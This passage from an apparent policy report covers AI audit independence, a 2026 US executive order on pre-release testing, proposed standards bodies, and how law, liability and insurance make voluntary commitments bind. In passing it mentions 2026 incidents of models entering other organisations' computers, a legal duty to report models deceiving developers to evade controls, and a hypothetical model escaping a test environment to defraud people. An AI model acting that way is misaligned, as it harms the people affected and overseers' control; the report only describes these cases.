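The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

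Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

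Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. A plant well over the limit therefore had much more to fear from an honest report than one slightly over.

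Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so they couldn't measure how much each contributed. Auditors under the new system reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the bonuses began, which is some evidence that the bonuses helped. The parts probably also depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable to auditors despite the re-checks.

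### What carries over to AI

Gujarat had certification and rotation, which are often suggested for keeping auditors independent, as well as penalties for lying. Its auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Changing who chooses and pays AI auditors would therefore probably do more good than adding qualifications for them.

AI developers could copy much of Gujarat's new system without a law. The signatories of the Joint Commitment could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on a saved copy of the same model. In one respect, this would be easier than rechecking a factory's emissions, which change from day to day, because a saved model stays the same. But nobody can re-measure a judgment such as whether a board committee is really independent.

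Re-checks also deter dishonesty only if an auditor has enough to lose. Suppose an auditor can gain 10 in future business by softening a report, and a second team checks one report in five. If getting caught costs the auditor 40, its expected loss is 8, so it still gains by softening the report. Raising the penalty to 60 makes the expected loss 12, which is enough to deter it. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, so the regulator could ban one and still have enough left. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer properly, banning one would remove a third of them, so the threat of a ban would be less credible.

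AI audits lack two other conditions that were present in Gujarat. The auditors there compared their readings with numerical legal limits, and AI has few of these. The plants also faced a regulator that could close them. Without similar enforcement, an honest AI audit might give the public better information but not change what the developer does.

Some companies also skip audits. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30% of the plants in the experiment's sample submitted none in a given year. Some had closed or turned out not to be eligible, but others risked the penalty. Under a voluntary scheme, an AI developer that expects a bad audit can decline to take part.

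### Testing by the US government

Government testers don't depend on fees from developers, but in the United States they still need developers to give them access voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can test a model and recommend changes, but it can't block a release.

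President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of the draft that he rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft had a much longer review period.

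The order's text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. It has three main steps:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
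3. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners who get early access, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days of government access are a maximum, so a developer that gave access for two days would still comply with the wording. They also count back from the release to trusted partners, which can come well before the public release. Models are covered based only on their hacking ability, not on other dangers such as help with biological weapons.

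The order sets no pass mark and gives nobody the power to delay a release. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. It names no participating companies and doesn't require the government to publish the results. Five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, attended the August meeting about the draft framework, but attending didn't commit them to submit a model.

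BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that a review lets officials and companies exchange information, while accountability also needs standards, transparency and independent evaluation. The organization runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, so it has an interest in the alternative it favours. But the order does fit its description of a review, because a company could ignore everything the NSA found without breaking any promise.

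The government has other ways to pressure developers. According to BBB National Programs, it took export control action over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's latest models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. A developer that fears such measures has a reason to cooperate with a voluntary review, but it can't be sure that cooperating will protect it, because the order doesn't link the review to export controls.

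### Proposals for a standing body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent testing organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers. According to SiliconANGLE, FINRA is a non-profit funded by the companies it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or ban them.

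Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a body that would set benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The body would start with tests developed in consultation with the companies, then write its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

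Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants industry to provide most of the funding for his proposed U.S.-led global AI watchdog, because testing needs expensive computing power and staff. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that most board members would be independent, with other seats for industry, government and open-source developers. The published plan leaves open who would appoint the independent members, which could matter more than how many there are.

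Other company leaders favored different forms of oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, while Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum to certify companies and countries.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were nonetheless working on a joint body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, Stan reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies had wanted federal oversight but decided to go ahead without it after the White House failed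 to agree on a draft order. They hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

This version of FINRA would be easier to ignore than the original, because an AI developer could leave it and keep selling its models, while a broker that leaves FINRA can lose its business. The companies haven't said what the new authority could do to a member that fails a test.

Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). About two weeks later, Trump announced the Joint Commitment. The two schemes could still coexist if the Joint Commitment's signatories agreed to hire only auditors that the authority had certified.

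Brundage and colleagues propose a market of private auditors instead of one testing body. The auditors would examine whole companies, including their security, their internal use of models and how they make safety decisions. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels, showing how much the auditor took on trust. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as the next goal for leading developers.

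They also want an "auditor of auditors", similar to the board created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of US public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints | Can a company leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators by invitation | Varies; METR has said it takes no fee | The developer | Yes |
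| June 2026 order | No fee in the order | The government supplies the testers | Yes |
| Hassabis's plan | Mostly industry | The body tests models itself; nobody named to appoint its board | Yes at first, later only by giving up the US market |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | Not announced | No law would stop it |
| Brundage and colleagues' plan | Open; they want alternatives to payment by the audited company | Open; standard terms would limit shopping for lenient auditors | Yes, unless customers, insurers or governments insist on an audit |

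### Independence, secrecy and scarce experts

A testing body can take industry funding and still be independent. Auditors in Gujarat probably stayed independent because plants couldn't replace them or change their fees after a bad report. A testing body could get similar protection from fixed contributions that members pay years in advance. Without this protection, a body funded equally by three founders would risk losing a third of its income if one threatened to leave over a failed test.

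An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on developers. METR has used free model access and computing credits from developers, and it needs their permission to see unreleased models. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings might worry that it won't be invited back, though METR has criticised Anthropic's risk assessment and continued to review the company's work.

Smaller companies also worry that the standards won't be independent of the largest developers. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest developers writing them. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff for a complex certification process, while start-ups don't. Hassabis's plan would exempt models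 below the frontier, which answers part of this objection. But a start-up that reached the frontier would face tests that its largest competitors had helped design.

Developers object that a thorough audit would expose trade secrets and details useful to attackers. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and to security firms they hire to break into their systems. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only a few members of the audit team would read it. The public would get a summary, and the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. This would protect secrets, but outsiders would have to trust the summary, which should at least state what the auditor asked to see and didn't get.

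The shortage of experts is harder to fix, because the people best able to test frontier models can usually earn more by building them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors pool their specialists and automate part of the work. They also want waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, which would protect independence but make experts even scarcer. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the problem well but could gain from more demand for audits.

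Elon Musk suggested that rival developers, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release, as Rubio-Licht reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). These testers would have plenty of expertise, but each would gain from delaying a competitor or learning its methods. Nuclear operators, by contrast, could inspect one another partly because they hardly competed.

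Amodei has proposed outside evaluators who would work inside a developer with "employee-like access". They would see decisions as the company made them, instead of reconstructing them later from records. But they might not change much if the company can ignore them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers also need measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to people outside the company, and a rule that companies must fix what the testers find.

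## How law, liability and purchasing make voluntary standards bind

Companies sometimes adopt a voluntary standard because they expect a law if they don't. European carmakers, for example, promised in 1998 to cut emissions while the European Commission was considering legislation. How much a company offers to avoid a law depends largely on how likely that law is.

### What a threat of regulation buys

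Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a polluter negotiating with a regulator when a law might pass. The polluter compares the cost of a voluntary agreement with the expected cost of the law, which is the law's cost multiplied by its chance of passing.

Suppose a law would require a developer to reach level 10 on a safety scale, and the cost of reaching a level is its square. The law would cost the developer 100. If it has a 25% chance of passing, its expected cost is 25, so the developer will voluntarily go as far as level 5, which also costs 25, to avoid the law. Waiting for the law would yield an average level of 2.5, so officials who care only about the level of safety gain from any agreement above that.

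| Chance that the law passes | Least that officials would accept | Most that the developer would offer |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4 | 2 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 81% | 8.1 | 9 |

Segerson and Miceli found that with a single company, there is always an agreement that both sides prefer to waiting for legislation. A stronger threat of legislation generally produces a stronger agreement. In the example, if the best level for society were 8, the developer would accept it only if the law had at least a 64% chance of passing, and even then it would push for less. When the threat is weak, officials may reasonably accept a weak standard because they expect even less from the legislature.

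Bargaining is harder with several companies than with one, because each would like the others to make the promise that holds off the law. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, still found that some companies have reason to join a voluntary agreement when the government threatens the whole industry with a tax. The rest benefit without joining, as in Barrett's model of treaties.

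The threat can also come from the public. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) modelled an industry whose customers can pay to campaign for a stricter law. The companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Suppose a campaign would raise safety to level 10, each level is worth 10 to the public, and campaigning costs 40. If the companies reach level 6 by themselves, a campaign would add four levels worth 40 in total, which only covers its cost, so nobody campaigns. If campaigning costs 70, level 3 is enough to prevent a campaign, and if it costs 100, the companies don't have to do anything.

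In the full model, companies can lobby too. If campaigning is easy enough for the public, companies may prefer a political fight to the large concession needed to prevent one. Voluntary action is therefore most likely when the public finds campaigning difficult but not hopeless.

Maxwell and colleagues looked for this pattern in American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which they describe as unregulated at the time. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. People who care about the environment may also choose to live in cleaner states. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction relies on assumptions about what drives membership, so the result supports the theory without proving it.

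They also concluded that, under some conditions, both companies and the public gain when voluntary action prevents a political fight. But their model assumes that companies can't reverse the voluntary step, for example because they have built it into their factories. An AI developer can edit its safety framework, so it could promise level 6, wait for public interest to fade, and then drop to level 3. Campaigners would then have to organise again.

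The public may also be satisfied too easily. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. If people react to AI standards the same way, a weak accord signed by all the leading developers could do more to prevent a law than a demanding one signed by only two.

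### The federal threat in 2026

The threat of US federal regulation was weak for most of 2026. In May, President Trump rejected a draft executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its release to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order he signed in June allows up to 30, according to BGR Group (2026).

The opening section of the signed order, as published by the White House, rejects "overly burdensome regulation". It does direct the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026), but that mainly puts users at legal risk, not developers.

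Congress posed a somewhat stronger threat. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Obernolte's office. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would still override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had already met opposition over its plan to override state laws, and Congress was at an impasse over AI, so the bill seemed unlikely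 to pass soon.

The threat models predict that companies will offer little under these conditions. The September Joint Commitment fits that prediction, since much of it repeats what signatories already did and nobody can penalise a breach. It also followed a summer of hacking incidents that had made regulation more likely.

But the accord may not have replaced any law. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may sponsor voluntary programmes because political opposition has made stronger measures impossible. On that view, the accord was the most that officials could get. The difference would affect how companies behave if the FRONTIER Act came close to a vote, because those that signed to prevent a law would then have a reason to offer more.

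### How an opt-in standard gains force

A standard can acquire consequences even if its authors never gave it any.

| Route | What triggers it | What ignoring it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also need revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar thresholds, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
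| EU Code of Practice | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU | A harder case to prove; fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| State safe harbours | A lawsuit by the state or, under some bills, by an injured person | Loss of a legal defence |
| Negligence law | A lawsuit by someone who was harmed | Damages, sometimes including punitive damages |
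| Consumer protection law | A misleading claim | Usually an order first, then large penalties for breaking it |
| Purchasing | A buyer puts the standard in a contract | Lost business; for false claims to the US government, up to three times its loss plus penalties |
| Insurance | An application for cover | Higher premiums or no cover |

### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), so a developer that violates its own framework now breaks the law. Catastrophic risks are those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance,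 autonomous crime or loss of control.

SB 53 also fills a gap in the White House and Seoul commitments, which set no date for publishing test results. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. A six-week delay in publishing, like the one for Grok 4 in 2025, would now probably be illegal for a model above the computing threshold. But the rule doesn't cover sharing a model mainly for others to develop or evaluate, and a company might try to claim that exception by calling a release experimental.

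The law sets few requirements for how strict a framework must be. It lists ten topics, including thresholds, security and the use of outside evaluators, and requires the developer to describe its approach to each. A developer with lax thresholds can comply by describing them accurately. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It might therefore relax a rule, release a model the next day and publish the change and its justification a month later, although a court could decide that the previously published version still applied.

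Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. Among other changes, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the definition of some safety incidents to require actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

The narrower definition matters for incidents like those of 2026, in which models entered other organisations' computers. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It must also report catastrophic harm, and any case where a model deceives the developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that only exposed some files would probably meet none of these tests.

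Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without a safeguard that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it was confident it had complied. The case shows how a vague framework can protect a company that is legally required to follow it.

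New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California usually allows, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Its requirements don't take effect until January 2027.

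### What signing the EU Code changes

The European Commission has said its checks on companies that signed the Code of Practice will focus on whether they follow it. The AI Act also binds developers that did not sign, but they have to show that their own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the Code, and should expect more requests for information.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. It can also fine a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's limit for one violation. The Commission can take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

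This protection is weaker than a full safe harbour, because a signatory can still violate the Act. A signatory that breaks the Code doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest proof of compliance. The Code still puts more pressure on companies than SB 53 does, because independent experts wrote its requirements and a company can't rewrite them just before a release.

### Safe harbours for following NIST or ISO

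Some American states reward companies for following a recognised standard. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* compares how state laws use such standards. Texas offers a legal defence to companies that follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or something similar. Colorado's original AI act required companies that use AI systems to follow such a framework and gave them a defence if they did, but a working group's proposed revision removed the references to outside standards. Montana requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk-management framework that takes outside standards into account.

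The Texas defence may not persuade many companies to adopt the framework. The state's law mainly forbids developing or using AI with intent to cause harm, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves, and few legitimate companies expect to be accused of that. The defence's most useful feature is probably that it also covers violations a company discovers itself, which gives companies a reason to look for them.

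According to Fryc, bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from some product liability lawsuits if they test and audit their systems in line with industry practice. Developers would also have to give the state's Attorney General information on training data, foreseeable risks and red-teaming results.

How much the public gains from such a bargain depends on the standard. NIST's framework sets no pass mark and ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system, so a company could earn protection with good paperwork even if its model is dangerous. Requiring test results would make this harder, although the company would still choose many of the tests.

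### Negligence and common practice

Negligence law can hold companies to voluntary standards they never adopted. Someone who suffers harm can sue a company for failing to take reasonable care, and American courts often look at industry standards to decide what was reasonable. If five of six developers test whether their models can help with cyberattacks, the sixth will find it harder to argue that skipping the test was reasonable. According to Fryc, courts have also admitted purely advisory guidelines as evidence.

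Following common practice doesn't guarantee protection from liability. In 1928 two tugboats off the New Jersey coast lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio, which would have brought a warning, and few tugs carried one at the time. An appeals court still held the owners responsible in 1932, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a useful device.

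Hand later suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and reduces the chance of a $2 billion disaster by one in a thousand. It prevents $2 million of harm on average, so skipping it would be negligent under this rule even if every rival skipped it too. In a case about an AI disaster, though, lawyers would dispute the one-in-a-thousand estimate at length.

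In product liability cases, courts instead decide whether a product was defective or lacked adequate warnings. Fryc reports that most states consider industry standards in these cases too, though a minority don't. Following a standard can also help a company avoid punitive damages. But courts have awarded them against manufacturers that followed industry standards while resisting a safer design for economic reasons or hiding a danger they knew about.

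Lawsuits work best when a victim can identify the harm and trace it to a company. A business whose AI agent deletes its records can do both. The victims of a biological attack would have trouble proving that the attack depended on one model's answers, and a large enough disaster would cause more damage than any developer could pay for.

### False claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company publishes a safety promise and then knowingly breaks it in a serious way, the promise can count as deceptive. The FTC has long treated privacy policies this way, including policies that no federal law required.

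The first breach usually costs a company little, because the FTC often begins with an order to stop, but violating that order can be very expensive. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News, the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation already gives developers a reason to compare what they publish with what their staff do, even though it isn't a finding that either company deceived anyone.

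California's SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believed its safeguards worked would probably not be liable.

### Buyers and insurers

A buyer can make a standard compulsory for its suppliers by writing it into a contract. The Defense Department does this with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information on contractors' computers. Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million in 2024 to settle claims that it hadn't met such requirements in government contracts. Buyers of AI systems could make safety standards binding in the same way.

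But buyers may not want more safety, and a large customer can punish a developer for keeping a voluntary rule. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to other defence contractors, and Anthropic sued.

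Insurers have more consistent reasons to care about safety, because they pay for accidents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and links insurance to audits against it. Other insurers have begun to use optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI, so customers may have to seek special cover. Insurers that offer it can ask about a company's safeguards before setting a price, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does.

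An insurer only cares about losses up to the limit of its policy. If a developer has $1 billion of cover and an accident could cause $50 billion of damage, the insurer gains nothing from a safeguard that reduces the damage from $50 billion to $10 billion.

### Whether companies promise less

Enforcing promises gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose a developer wants to publish 20 safety promises and thinks it has a 95% chance of keeping each, so it expects to break one on average. If breaking a promise only leads to criticism, it may publish all 20. If it could also lead to a lawsuit, its lawyers may recommend publishing only the 12 easiest to keep, or replacing "we will" with "we may".

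The frameworks rewritten since SB 53 are some evidence of this, though hard to interpret. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for it and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and able to go further. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, the company removed the commitment to pause from the voluntary policy and added a roadmap of goals it called nonbinding. A company worried about enforcement could be expected to make these changes.

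Anthropic gave other reasons for the rewrite, including ambiguous tests and competition, and it had supported SB 53. Separating the two documents could protect ambitious promises if it lets a company state an aim without making it a legal duty. Developers also used weak language before the law existed. OpenAI adopted its loosely worded rule on sufficient safeguards in April 2025, and xAI published the procedures it "may utilize" that August, a month before Newsom signed the bill.

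Researchers could test the effect by counting developers' firm commitments before and after the law, among companies above and below the $500 million revenue threshold. There are so few frontier developers, though, that one company rewriting its commitments could decide the result. Lawmakers can limit the effect by requiring a minimum set of commitments, which the EU Code comes closer to doing than SB 53 does.

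### Private standards or binding law

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend private standards as the best available option. They argue that people who work with a technology understand it better than legislators do and can change a standard faster than a law. Competing standards also let companies find out what works, they argue, and a standard can apply across borders. They accept that private standards aren't binding and that industry can capture them, but think better procedures and government support can reduce these problems. They also argue that critics shouldn't compare standards with a perfect regulator, since none exists.

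That demand is fair, but it applies to standards too. Mueller and Yoo rely heavily on examples from the internet, mobile networks and other digital technologies, where companies often follow a standard because their products won't connect otherwise. Companies have no such reason to adopt a costly test for biological risks. The argument is stronger on who should write the technical details than on whether companies should be free to ignore them. The EU already combines expert drafting with legal duties.

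*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license several private regulators, and that developers could choose to be certified by one of them. Each regulator would set its own safety and security standards and audit developers against them every year. In return, a certified developer couldn't be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the regulator withdrew its certificate.

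Ball thinks courts are poorly suited to govern AI development. He expects that juries without technical knowledge would set the first standards, in whatever cases happened to arise, and that victims would tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. He cites estimates that victims receive only about half the money courts award in such cases. He argues that AI developers should be protected from liability when customers misuse their products, much as electricity companies are.

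The comparison between AI developers and power companies is imperfect, because a developer can train its model to refuse a request, while a power company can't tell what a customer is doing with the current. Ball's plan also depends on the threat of the lawsuits he wants to limit. If a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $5 million a year, it won't spend $8 million a year on certification and safeguards to avoid them. Competition between private regulators could also push standards down, as in Lerner and Tirole's model of companies choosing a friendly certifier. Ball answers that the government could revoke a lax regulator's licence, but this works only if officials notice the problem before an accident.

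The protection would leave some important cases to the courts. Ball writes that a developer probably should face liability if its model escapes a test environment and defrauds people. The hacking incidents of 2026 resembled that scenario more than customer misuse.

The draft bill from June borrowed part of the idea but made participation mandatory. It would have required large developers to undergo twice-yearly audits by licensed private organisations, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It would have given the liability shield to the auditors.

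Dario Amodei wants the government to have more power than either plan provides. In November 2026 he proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, government authority to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Voluntary promises can't easily secure that wait, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals. Axios reported that David Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that it would make regulation favor established companies such as Anthropic.

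Sacks has a point about costs. If compliance costs every company $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Leading developers also know the tests better than newcomers do, and may have helped design them. Lawmakers can reduce the cost advantage with exemptions like the revenue threshold in SB 53.

Other parts of Amodei's plan would mostly restrict the leaders. A compulsory wait before using a much stronger model does the most harm to whichever company has that model and gives its trailing competitors time to catch up. Keeping standards voluntary doesn't prevent capture either. Zuckerberg drafted the Joint Commitment, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up the authority that would write standards for the whole frontier industry.
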